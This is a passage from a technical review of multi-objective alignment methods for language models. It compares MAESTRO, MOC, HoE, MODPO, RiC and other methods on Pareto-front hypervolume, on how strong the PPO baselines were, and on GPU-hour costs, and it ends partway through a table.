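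The developer still has to decide which preference vectors to use in training. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed ways of sampling them on HH-RLHF. Sampling mostly balanced weights gave the best of the three fronts for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness. A fixed distribution can also neglect preferences that are hard to satisfy. Suppose 10% of the sampled preferences are hard. A change that raises weighted reward by 1 point on the other 90% and lowers it by 1 point on the hard 10% raises the average by 0.8 points, so training on the average favors that change.

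MAESTRO therefore adjusts the sampling as training proceeds. Its goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{J}(\theta,\mathbf{w})\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and J contains its average reward on each objective when the prompt states w. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that sum to 1 and has one parameter, α, for each objective. With two objectives and both parameters at 1, every preference vector is equally likely. Raising both makes balanced vectors more common, lowering both makes extreme ones more common, and raising only one shifts the sampling toward that objective. Training changes θ to increase the weighted reward and changes α to sample more of the preferences for which that reward is low.

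Each round has six steps.

1. Take eight prompts, draw a preference vector for each, generate responses and score them on every objective.
2. Convert each score into a smoothed rank between 0 and 1 within the batch, and combine the ranks using w. The conversion prevents an objective with larger numbers from dominating.
3. Adjust α so that preferences with low combined ranks become more likely.
4. Take 64 prompts, draw new preference vectors from the adjusted distribution, and generate and score responses.
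5. Estimate a separate advantage for each objective. The model has one value head per objective, which is a small output layer that predicts the reward for that objective.
6. Add up the advantages in the proportions that w gives, and update the model with PPO.

Step 3 multiplies each α by exp(−ηg), where g is an estimate of how much the average combined rank would rise if that α rose. With two objectives, η is 0.1, so a g of 0.5 lowers α by about 5%.

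Steps 5 and 6 make the model respond to the stated weights. Suppose a response scores 2 points higher than expected on harmlessness and 1 point lower on helpfulness. If the prompt puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness and the rest on helpfulness, the combined advantage is 1.4, and the update makes the response more likely. If the prompt puts only 20% on harmlessness, the combined advantage is −0.4, and the update makes the response less likely.

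Lee and colleagues prove that a single model within a small distance ε of the best achievable weighted reward for every preference vector would also be within ε of the optimum of the max–min goal. The proof does not show that a 7B model can get that close. They acknowledge that the rank-based signal in steps 2 and 3 is a heuristic that does not follow the goal's exact gradient. The case for adaptive sampling therefore depends on experiments. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's fronts matched or beat those from all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives.

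### MAESTRO's results

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five baselines, using Llama-2 7B and the same training data and reward models for every method. All the methods used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. The BeaverTails experiments used about 30,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. Two reward models built on GPT-2 scored harmlessness and helpfulness, and a classifier scored humor. These three models provided both the training rewards and the main evaluation scores.

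The Bone Soups baseline merges PPO-trained models, as Rewarded Soups does, but trains each one on a mixture of rewards, here 70% of one objective and 30% of the other. The Panacea baseline, the conditioned model from Zhong and colleagues, receives w through scaling factors inside its LoRA matrices and samples w from a fixed distribution.

The table gives hypervolumes for eleven preference vectors, as means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

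| Method | Harmless–helpful (BeaverTails) | Humor–helpful (BeaverTails) | Summary quality–faithfulness (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 1.478 ± 0.111 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 1.470 ± 0.026 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 5.540 ± 0.137 | 0.923 ± 0.024 |
| Panacea | 7.717 ± 0.320 | 4.464 ± 0.093 | 0.790 ± 0.019 |
| RiC | 6.603 ± 0.220 | 4.547 ± 0.493 | 1.321 ± 0.035 |

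On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's hypervolume is 12% larger than Bone Soups' and 60% larger than RiC's. When humor replaces harmlessness, the leads grow to 27% and 95%. These gaps are several times the standard deviations. On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups are effectively tied, and RiC is about 11% behind them.

The gaps are probably smaller for summaries because the objectives hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues took pairs of responses from the SFT model and checked how often two reward models gave the higher score to the same response. The harmlessness and helpfulness models did so for only 26% of pairs, so improving one score usually lowers the other. The summary quality and faithfulness models did so for 44%, near the roughly 50% at which unrelated scores would match, which leaves little trade-off between them.

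Reinforcement learning did not guarantee a good Pareto front. RiC beat Rewarded Soups and Panacea on summaries and matched Panacea on humor and helpfulness, so MAESTRO's advantage must come partly from how it uses PPO.

The adaptive sampling is meant to raise the reward for the preferences on which a model does worst, and on BeaverTails it seems to have done so. Across the eleven preference vectors for harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest weighted reward was 0.760 for MAESTRO, 0.407 for Bone Soups and 0.024 for RiC. On summaries, Bone Soups did best by this measure.

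MAESTRO also worked on objectives it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the prefix to name the other pair. Its responses covered a range four to five times as wide as the SFT model's did with the same prompts. MODPO would need a new model for each preference vector on the new pair.

MORLHF appears in the plots but not in the hypervolume table. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded the front from eleven separate PPO runs, using less than a tenth of the GPU hours. If a separate model is perfectly trained for one preference vector, a conditioned model under the same KL penalty cannot earn a higher weighted reward at that vector. So where MAESTRO did better, the separate runs had probably stopped short of their optimum.

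The KL penalty complicates this comparison. All the PPO methods used the same β, but it can restrain a conditioned model and a separate model by different amounts. Halving β on HH-RLHF improved MAESTRO's fronts. However, Lee and colleagues also doubled the target KL divergence in those runs, so the model may simply have moved further from the SFT model, a distance that hypervolume does not measure.

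The choice of baselines is the main limitation for the wider question. RiC is the only baseline close to an offline method, and it included its usual extra stage, which generates 20,000 new responses per iteration. Lee and colleagues did not include MODPO or ParetoHqD, the methods that beat MORLHF in earlier experiments. They tried MO-ODPO, an online version of DPO, but its fronts collapsed in their setup.

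Some of the baselines may also have performed below their best. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Panacea because they had no code that would run in their setting, though they tried three learning rates for it. They ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step because the released code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. The Bone Soups front collapsed at some reward mixtures, including the one its original paper recommends. MAESTRO stayed ahead of Bone Soups at each of three learning rates, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain that lead. They did not run this check for RiC.

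### *One Model for All* and its MODPO baseline

He and colleagues provide a second test of a PPO-trained conditioned model, and theirs includes MODPO. Their method, MOC (Multi-Objective Control), also puts w in the prompt and has one value head per objective. The difference is a second term in the training goal:

$$\max_{\theta}\; c_1\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{J}(\theta,\mathbf{w}) \;-\; c_2\,\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{MSE}(\bar{\mathbf{r}},\mathbf{w})-\phi\big)$$

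The first term is the usual weighted goal. The second penalizes the model when its average normalized rewards, r̄, are too far from the preference vector, w. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two, and φ, set to 0.1, is the amount of difference that goes unpenalized. For example, if w is (0.8, 0.2) and the rewards are (0.9, 0.5), the mean squared difference is 0.05 and there is no penalty. If the rewards are (0.5, 0.9), the difference is 0.29 and the penalty is 0.19. At each update, MOC chooses c₁ and c₂ to find a direction that improves both terms, if one exists. It estimates this direction from the advantages, so it doesn't have to compute a full gradient for every objective.

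He and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with LoRA on HH-RLHF prompts. MOC, RiC and Rewarded Soups had eleven preference vectors, and MORLHF had five.

| Objectives | MOC | RiC | MORLHF | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless–helpful | 10.220 | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |
| Humor–helpful | 14.176 | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |

MOC had the largest hypervolume on both pairs of objectives, but standard MORLHF did not clearly beat RiC. RiC was 2% ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness, and MORLHF was 1% ahead on humor and helpfulness. With six more preference vectors, MORLHF might have closed the 2% gap. These results support the claim that the best PPO methods beat RiC, but not that all multi-objective PPO methods do.

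An ablation by He and colleagues, which removed one part of the method at a time, also supports this. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had a hypervolume of 10.905. Removing the penalty term left a conditioned model trained on the ordinary weighted goal, and the hypervolume fell to 6.334. With only the penalty term, it was 1.869.

MOC's lead over RiC varied a lot between tests. On harmlessness, helpfulness and humor together, MOC scored 50.331 and RiC 27.629. On humor and helpfulness alone, MOC's hypervolume was more than double RiC's in the main test, but the lead fell to between 2% and 21% when He and colleagues used four sets of random weights that were not in MOC's training set. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lead grew from 10% in the main test to between 35% and 60% with the random weights.

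On harmlessness and helpfulness, MODPO's hypervolume was 3.745, far below MOC's 10.220 and RiC's 9.257. However, He and colleagues trained MODPO at only one preference vector, (0.5, 0.5), to save compute, and a single model can cover only one rectangle. In the earlier three-point example, the whole front has a hypervolume of 13, while the middle point alone has 9. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a full set of MODPO models would have a worse front than MOC. A fairer test would compare MODPO's model with MOC's responses at (0.5, 0.5), or train MODPO at all eleven vectors.

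### Balancing the objectives during an update

Other methods try to stop one objective from crowding out the rest. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by rescaling gradients. In an ordinary weighted sum, an objective with a gradient four times as long as another's has four times the influence on the update when their weights are equal. The paper's P-GAPO method scales every gradient to the same length before applying the weights. To save memory, it uses only the gradients of the model's last layer.

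Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of 83,400 preference records for helpfulness and harmlessness, at four preference vectors. P-GAPO did better than MORLHF in most cases when the weights were fairly balanced (0.4 and 0.6), but MORLHF was slightly better when one objective had a weight of 0.8. They attribute this to MORLHF pursuing the main objective directly, which helps when the other objective matters little. The P-GAPO and MORLHF fronts both completely dominated the Rewarded Soups front.

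GAPO, a version without preference weights, scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, up from 2.33 and 1.78 for the SFT model. PPO trained on helpfulness alone scored about 2 points higher than GAPO on helpfulness (9.52) but almost 20 points lower on harmlessness (−11.77). Every baseline in these tests also used reinforcement learning, so the results show that MORLHF can be improved at balanced weights but not whether the improved version beats an offline method.

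Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an alternative to PPO that needs no value function. It generates several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) builds on this method by normalizing each objective's rewards before combining them, so that an objective does not dominate just because its scores vary more widely. According to earlier research that *MO-GRPO* cites, PPO is also sensitive to the scale of rewards. A MORLHF run on unscaled rewards may therefore weight the objectives quite differently from how the developer intended.

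*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and bases the advantages on dominance. Its method, ParetoPO, has an AI agent attempt each question several times and ranks the attempts. Rank 1 contains the attempts that no other attempt dominates, rank 2 contains those that only rank-1 attempts dominate, and so on. With three ranks, the starting advantages are 3, 2 and 1. The preference weights then adjust each advantage by at most half a point, so an attempt never gets a higher advantage than one in a better rank.

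On mathematics and question-answering tasks, ParetoPO found better trade-offs than methods with fixed weights. Its two objectives were to answer correctly and to make few calls to tools such as search engines. Neither objective involves human preference labels, so the result is not direct evidence about methods like MODPO, which learn from such labels.

### Hierarchical experts

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses much less reinforcement learning. Its method, HoE, starts from existing models that each specialize in one objective. It compresses each model's changes into LoRA matrices, called experts, and merges these to create further experts for intermediate preferences. PPO trains only small routers, which set how much each expert contributes for a given input.

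Li, Du and colleagues treat MORLHF as the theoretical upper bound and report that HoE came close to it across seven two-objective tests. HoE's fronts fully dominated those of Rewarded Soups. HoE also did better than RiC in five of the seven tests, though RiC was slightly ahead at a few weightings, including some for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers think the stage in which RiC uses newly generated responses helps it with strongly conflicting objectives.

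They also tested MODPO on BeaverTails and say that it "falls significantly short". They support this with a plot but give no hypervolume. Their finding conflicts with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose MODPO models matched or beat MORLHF on the same dataset. The two papers used different training setups, so neither result shows how MODPO would perform in the other setup.

HoE also extends the comparison with RiC to five objectives: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table gives the unweighted average of the five scores. Complexity and verbosity each had the weight shown in the first column, and the other three objectives split the remaining weight equally.

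| Weight on complexity and on verbosity | HoE | RiC | MOD | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 62.10 | 61.08 | 60.00 | 58.24 |
| 0.25 | 62.08 | 60.52 | 60.26 | 58.44 |
| 0.33 | 62.10 | 59.58 | 60.50 | 58.90 |

A plain average gives every objective equal weight, regardless of the preferences the models were supposed to follow. In the last row, RiC scored higher than HoE on complexity and verbosity, the two most heavily weighted objectives. HoE still leads after the weights are applied, by about 54.5 to 53.4, but the gap narrows from 2.5 points to 1.1. RiC was also ahead of Rewarded Soups in every row.

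### RiC against the same baseline in three papers

Three hypervolume comparisons for harmlessness and helpfulness include both RiC and Rewarded Soups. All three used Llama-2 7B and eleven preference vectors for both methods, but the better method differed between comparisons.

| Comparison | Prompts | Rewarded Soups | RiC | RiC's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 0.3605 | 0.6325 | +75% |
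| He and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 8.905 | 9.257 | +4% |
| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails | 8.790 | 6.603 | −25% |

The papers measure hypervolume on different scales, so the sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable, but the change in which method leads is still striking. Prompt length may explain part of it. Lee and colleagues note that BeaverTails prompts are longer than those in HH-RLHF, so instructions at the start of the prompt may have less influence. This may hurt RiC, which relies on the scores in its prompt, whereas Rewarded Soups puts the preferences into the model's parameters. But prompt length cannot explain why RiC's lead is 75% in one HH-RLHF comparison and 4% in the other. Differences in the reference points and in how well each group trained its PPO models could account for some of that gap.

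## How strong the PPO baselines were

MORLHF and MODPO have the same optimum, so if MORLHF does worse, it means that its PPO runs stopped short of that optimum or that its reward models moved them away from it. Beating MORLHF is strong evidence for an offline method only if the PPO runs were done well, and papers differ greatly in how much they report about those runs.

### What each paper discloses

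| PPO setting | MODPO experiments | ParetoHqD experiments | MAESTRO experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Safety: a linear layer on the starting model for each objective. Question answering: the same for overall preference, public models for the rest | Public models, including GPT-2 models for harmlessness and helpfulness | The same public models as in the ParetoHqD experiments |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.1 and 0.5 for safety, 0.5 for question answering | Not reported | 0.2, with a target divergence of 3 |
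| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Not reported | 10⁻⁵ |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | Not reported | 1 |
| Batch size | 64 | Not reported | 64 |
| Random seeds | Not reported | Not reported | 5, but no averages for MORLHF |
| Two-objective preference vectors for MORLHF | 6 for safety, 4 for question answering | 5 | 11 |
| Tuning of MORLHF | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Zhou and colleagues gave PPO and MODPO the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The same settings may not be fair to both, because the two losses behave differently. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO and DPO on single rewards, with a learning rate ten times as high for PPO as for DPO.

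The learning rate in the MODPO experiments is not an obvious mistake, even though it is much higher than the one Lee and colleagues used, because the two rates are on different scales. LoRA normally multiplies its added matrices by a constant, which is 1/64 in the MODPO experiments and 2 in the MAESTRO experiments. Once multiplied by these constants, the rates differ by less than a factor of three.

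The MODPO paper's PPO runs were short, though. Zhou and colleagues trained on 8,000 safety examples, so three passes would produce about 24,000 responses per run, assuming one response per example in each pass. Xu and colleagues made five passes over HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 comparisons, so on the same assumption their PPO runs each produced more than 800,000 responses. But Zhou and colleagues tested their models after every tenth of a pass until training converged, and they plotted only results that lay on a front, so a PPO run that peaked early and then got worse could still contribute its best model.

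In their question-answering test, both methods appear to have missed available reward. A best-of-12 baseline, which samples 12 answers from the starting model and keeps the one the reward models score highest, scored far above both MODPO and MORLHF without any training of the language model. Much better answers were therefore common enough to appear in 12 attempts. The strong KL penalty explains some of the shortfall, since it discourages a trained model from moving far from the starting model to gain reward. However, best-of-12 also stays fairly close to the starting model. Its KL divergence is about 1.6 by the formula that Zhou and colleagues use, while MODPO's safety models at the same β averaged about 3.

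Gu and colleagues name their reward models, base model and LoRA settings but give almost no details of the PPO training, so the models' answers are better evidence of how strong the baseline was. They counted an answer as collapsed if it repeated any short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. By that measure, 35% of answers from MORLHF, the PPO baseline, collapsed, compared with 14% for MODPO and 7% for ParetoHqD. When a user described a plan to extort money from a company's chief executive, the MORLHF model replied with the word "What?" twelve times.

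Gu and colleagues blame linear scalarization, which they say teaches a model conflicting patterns. Their own measurements suggest a simpler cause:

- The base model's answers collapsed 18.6% of the time.
- After ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset, the rate was 35.7%. The weighted sum can't be responsible, because ranking the examples by weighted sum and then keeping all of them selects nothing.
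- When Gu and colleagues used the weighted sum to choose only 100 examples, the rate was 6.7%, close to the 6.1% they got with preference directions.

MORLHF started from a model fine-tuned on the training set and ended with 35.4% of its answers collapsed. PPO therefore seems to have started from a damaged model and failed to repair it. The KL penalty would have made repair harder, since it discourages moving away from the starting model. Collapse doesn't fully explain MORLHF's low hypervolume, because RiC's answers collapsed even more often (42%) and RiC still scored much higher. But this baseline is weak evidence of how ParetoHqD would compare with well-trained PPO.

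In the MAESTRO experiments, PPO trains both the proposed method and most of the baselines, so there was more incentive to tune it well than in the MODPO experiments. Lee and colleagues report their settings in full, but their MORLHF runs are the least documented part of the comparison because they appear only in plots and were not included in the learning-rate check. If those eleven runs were weak, they would have been easier for MAESTRO to match, just as a weak baseline would have been easier for MODPO to beat.

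### Two explanations for MORLHF's losses

Zhou and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each task. In question answering, they suspect the cause is the discrete rewards for relevance and factuality. A small change in wording can flip such a score, so similar answers may receive quite different rewards, and PPO has to average out this noise over many samples. MODPO uses the same scores in its margin, but each stored pair keeps the same margin throughout training.

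This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because MORLHF also lost in the pairing with completeness, which has a continuous score. Developers can also fix the problem it describes. Lee and colleagues scored humor and faithfulness with classifiers and used the raw outputs as rewards instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Zhou and colleagues do not report a MORLHF run with smoother rewards like these, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain.

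The MODPO paper explains the safety results by saying that PPO finds refusals more easily than helpful answers. However, PPO started from the model that had generated the BeaverTails responses. MODPO learned from 8,000 stored pairs, or 16,000 responses, and PPO could sample a similar number from the same source, so helpful answers can't have been much rarer for PPO than for MODPO at the start of training. They may have become rarer later if early updates pushed the model toward refusals. More samples per prompt or a slower start to training might have prevented that.

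### The reward models behind the safety results

PPO and MODPO also received their harmlessness scores from different kinds of model. For MORLHF, the PPO baseline, Zhou and colleagues trained explicit reward models, each a linear layer on top of the starting model's internal representation of a response. For MODPO, they used a full language model trained with DPO. They don't report whether they also trained the network beneath the linear layer. If they didn't, PPO had a much cruder signal to follow.

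In their ablation, MODPO did about as well with an explicit reward model, but this is weaker evidence that such a model was good enough for PPO. MODPO needs scores only for stored responses, which come from the same dataset as the reward model's training examples, whereas PPO needs scores for thousands of new responses and moves the model toward whichever score highest, even if the reward model is wrong about them. An explicit reward model could therefore be accurate enough for MODPO's margin term and still mislead PPO. In the test with relabeled data, any such errors would have lowered MORLHF's results, because the final scores came from separate reward models trained on the full dataset. Running PPO on the DPO-trained model's scores would have shown whether the explicit reward model held MORLHF back.

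The question-answering results are the clearest case of PPO runs falling short. MORLHF lost there on the same rewards it had trained against, so poor reward models can't explain the result.

### Why RiC and Rewarded Soups change places

Comparing RiC with Rewarded Soups is another way to check the baselines, because Gu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both included the two methods only for comparison and had no direct stake in which one won. RiC's hypervolume was 75% higher than that of Rewarded Soups in the helpful-assistant test by Gu and colleagues. In the BeaverTails tests by Lee and colleagues, it was 25% lower for harmlessness and helpfulness and 18% lower for humor and helpfulness, but it was 43% higher on their summarization task.

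Rewarded Soups also has a higher average weighted reward than RiC over the eleven preference vectors on both BeaverTails pairs. On summaries, the two methods nearly tie, at 0.331 for RiC and 0.329 for Rewarded Soups.

Several possible causes can be ruled out. Both groups used the same base model, LoRA rank and scaling, and reward models. The objectives also conflict to the same degree in both datasets, since the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on 26% of pairs in each.

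HH-RLHF does have about five times as many examples as the BeaverTails training set. This probably matters more to RiC, which learns mainly from stored responses, than to PPO, which needs only the prompts. The longer prompts in BeaverTails may also have hurt RiC, but this can't be a general rule, because RiC won on summarization, where the prompts contain Reddit posts of up to 1,200 characters.

The summarization result also shows that beating Rewarded Soups does not always mean beating PPO. Bone Soups used the same PPO settings with different reward mixtures and merging, and its hypervolume was 59% larger. Rewarded Soups therefore did badly on summaries because of how it merged two specialists, not because PPO can't produce good compromises.

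The task alone can therefore change which of the two methods does better, even when the same group runs both with the same code. The task is less likely to explain the 75% lead, since He and colleagues found a lead of only 4% on the same dataset. Rewarded Soups is especially sensitive to poor PPO training, because all eleven of its points come from the same two PPO models, and a defect in either affects most of the front. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, 31% of Rewarded Soups' answers collapsed. Gu and colleagues also trained every model with 8-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers at low precision, while Lee and colleagues list no quantization among their settings. Lee and colleagues also ran HH-RLHF, which would allow a direct comparison, but they published plots for it without hypervolumes.

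### What happened when researchers tuned PPO for a single reward

A similar dispute arose earlier over single rewards. By 2024, models trained with DPO were doing well on academic benchmarks, while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude relied on reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues asked whether better PPO training would resolve the discrepancy. They began with a basic version of PPO that used a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another:

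- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch, so that a few extreme values do not dominate the update.
- A larger batch, of 512 responses by default, gives a less noisy estimate of which responses are good.
- A moving reference model slowly follows the model in training, which loosens the pull toward the original SFT model.

They tested the changes on HH-RLHF, where a reward model not used in training scored the answers, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest column gives the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts.

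| Model | HH-RLHF reward | APPS | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On programming, the three changes determined whether PPO helped. Basic PPO solved less than half as many APPS problems as the model it started from, while the full version beat that model by almost 6 percentage points. On dialogue, the changes raised PPO's score by only 0.012, and even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. Zhou and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also used batches of 64, and these results suggest that the small batch size was not what held back MORLHF on conversational tasks.

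The KL coefficient mattered much more on dialogue. When Xu and colleagues doubled β from 0.1 to 0.2, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.629, losing almost half of its gain over the SFT model. DPO's score fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. This resembles the MODPO results, in which MORLHF fell further behind at the higher β. The β values are not comparable between papers, since the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

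One of Xu and colleagues' tests involved two objectives, helpfulness and safety. SafeRLHF labels responses for each, and they merged the labels into one preference, for the more helpful response if both responses were safe and for the safer one otherwise. The table shows how the results depended on the starting model and the data. Higher helpfulness and lower harm are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
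|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from a general SFT model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO from a model also fine-tuned on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO from the general SFT model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO from the model fine-tuned on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |

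PPO from the better starting model dominates every DPO model in the table. DPO results also vary far more than PPO results, with the share of safe responses ranging from 55% to 96%. A careless DPO baseline can therefore mislead as much as a careless PPO baseline.

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's sensitivity by showing that its loss allows more solutions than PPO does. They prove that any model PPO can reach from a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the other models that minimize it. Suppose the dataset contains only one comparison, in which response A beats response B. A model that never gives B minimizes the DPO loss, even if it gives a third response, C, 90% of the time. PPO would not produce that model if the starting model never gave C, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

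Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage for PPO. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a chat model based on Llama 2, with each algorithm on five preference datasets and evaluated the models on eleven benchmarks. PPO's average was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The safety gain came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

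On HH-RLHF, a dataset used in many front comparisons, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO averaged 57.9 and DPO 57.8 across skills such as coding and factual knowledge. Xu and colleagues measured conversation quality on the same dataset and found a wide gap. The benefit of PPO on HH-RLHF may therefore be large for the qualities the preference labels describe and negligible for everything else. Front comparisons measure the labeled qualities, so the results of Xu and colleagues are more relevant to them.

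Ivison and colleagues also tested whether better reward models would help. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the gain of best-of-16 sampling over the SFT model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. However, it raised the average after PPO training only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better mathematics. The larger model also made PPO less sensitive to low values of β. This suggests that the small GPT-2 reward models in the front comparisons may have made tuning harder, but that larger ones would not necessarily have produced a much better front.

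A poor choice of prompts lowered PPO's scores far more. Ivison and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model with PPO and the 70B reward model, which averaged 65.8, against 64.1 for DPO. When they added extra mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training set, the average dropped to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. The same mixture had lowered the 13B model's score by only 0.4 points. PPO can thus fail badly with settings that worked elsewhere, which is a good reason to distrust baselines based on a single untuned run.

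### From one reward to a front

For a fixed preference vector, MORLHF is ordinary PPO on a single weighted reward, so anything that improves PPO on one reward should be able to improve the corresponding point on a front. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that changing the learning rate moved the fronts of both MAESTRO and Bone Soups outward or inward and changed their length. A single untuned setting can therefore make a PPO front look worse and narrower than it would with tuning.

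The size of PPO's lead over DPO is harder to apply to the offline methods in Pareto front comparisons, because they are not plain DPO. MODPO uses reward models for all but one of its objectives. RiC and ParetoHqD train on responses their own models generated, which makes them closer to the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues also tested. In iterative DPO, the model repeatedly generates new responses and a reward model labels them. This method scored 0.678 on HH-RLHF, closing more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF it matched PPO's safety but remained far behind on helpfulness.

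Training for a front also raises a tuning problem that doesn't arise with one reward. If two objectives conflict, their scores partly cancel in a weighted sum, so the combined reward varies less from one response to the next. Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of about −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness. If two rewards have this correlation and the same standard deviation, a sum that weights each at 0.5 has only about 42% of that standard deviation. The KL penalty does not shrink with it, so a β that suits the ends of the front is more than twice as strong in the middle, relative to the reward.

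Xu and colleagues found that doubling β hurt PPO much more than DPO, so MORLHF may be weakest for the balanced preferences that a front is meant to cover. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with their rescaled gradients beating MORLHF at fairly balanced weights but not when one objective had a weight of 0.8. Testing this explanation would require tuning β and the learning rate separately for balanced and extreme weights, which none of the three papers reports doing for MORLHF.

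## What a whole front costs in GPU hours

Training multi-objective PPO already takes a lot of compute, and tuning it separately at every preference vector would take more. The main practical reason to choose an offline method is that it needs less compute, which several papers measure in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, so a run that uses eight of them for 30 minutes takes four GPU hours. The method that takes the fewest GPU hours to train one model does not always take the fewest to produce a whole front.

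### Cost per model and cost per front

Zhou and colleagues timed single models for safety and question answering. Gu and colleagues give totals for whole fronts on HH-RLHF, and Lee and colleagues do the same on BeaverTails. The other figure in each row is the single-model time multiplied by the number of models, or the total divided by it. All the models have about 7B parameters and were trained with LoRA on two objectives.

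| Task and GPU type | Method | Models trained | Hours per model | Hours per front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, A100 | MORLHF | 6 | 13.8 | 82.8 |
| Safety, A100 | MODPO | 6 | 4.0 | 24.0 |
| Question answering, A100 | MORLHF | 4 | 34.0 | 136.0 |
| Question answering, A100 | MODPO | 4 | 9.4 | 37.6 |
| HH-RLHF, V100 | MORLHF | 5 | 454.57 | 2,272.84 |
| HH-RLHF, V100 | MODPO | 5 | 102.84 | 514.19 |
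| HH-RLHF, V100 | Rewarded Soups | 2 | 461.84 | 923.68 |
| HH-RLHF, V100 | RiC | 1 | 132.47 | 132.47 |
| HH-RLHF, V100 | ParetoHqD | 11 | 5.08 | 55.87 |
| BeaverTails, A100 | MORLHF | 11 | 9.27 | 101.94 |
| BeaverTails, A100 | Rewarded Soups | 2 | 9.27 | 18.53 |
| BeaverTails, A100 | Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 20.37 |
| BeaverTails, A100 | RiC | 1 | 20.12 | 20.12 |
| BeaverTails, A100 | MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

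MORLHF took about 3.5 times as many GPU hours as MODPO on safety, 3.6 times as many on question answering and 4.4 times as many on HH-RLHF. The ratio is the same per model and per front because both methods train one model for each preference vector. PPO is slower mainly because it generates every response one token at a time, while MODPO processes each stored response in a single pass.

The HH-RLHF totals understate the gap between these two methods and the rest because they cover only five preference vectors. With eleven, MORLHF would have taken about 5,000 GPU hours and MODPO about 1,130.

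### Why one PPO run costs 9 hours in one paper and 455 in another

The ratio of MORLHF's GPU hours to MODPO's is fairly stable, but the GPU hours for one MORLHF model differ by a factor of 49 between the BeaverTails and HH-RLHF experiments. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the difference, because it timed MORLHF and RiC on HH-RLHF with A100s instead of V100s.

Their own method, UC-MOA, resembles RiC but puts a single code in the prompt instead of reward scores. It starts from a library of utility functions, small neural networks that each represent one kind of user by turning a response's rewards into one number. For each stored response, UC-MOA finds the function that ranks it highest relative to the rest of the data and adds that function's code to the prompt. After fine-tuning, the developer selects a trade-off by giving the matching code. Optional further rounds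 train the model on its own best new responses, so the full method is only partly offline.

The table gives total GPU hours for two objectives and ten preferences.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
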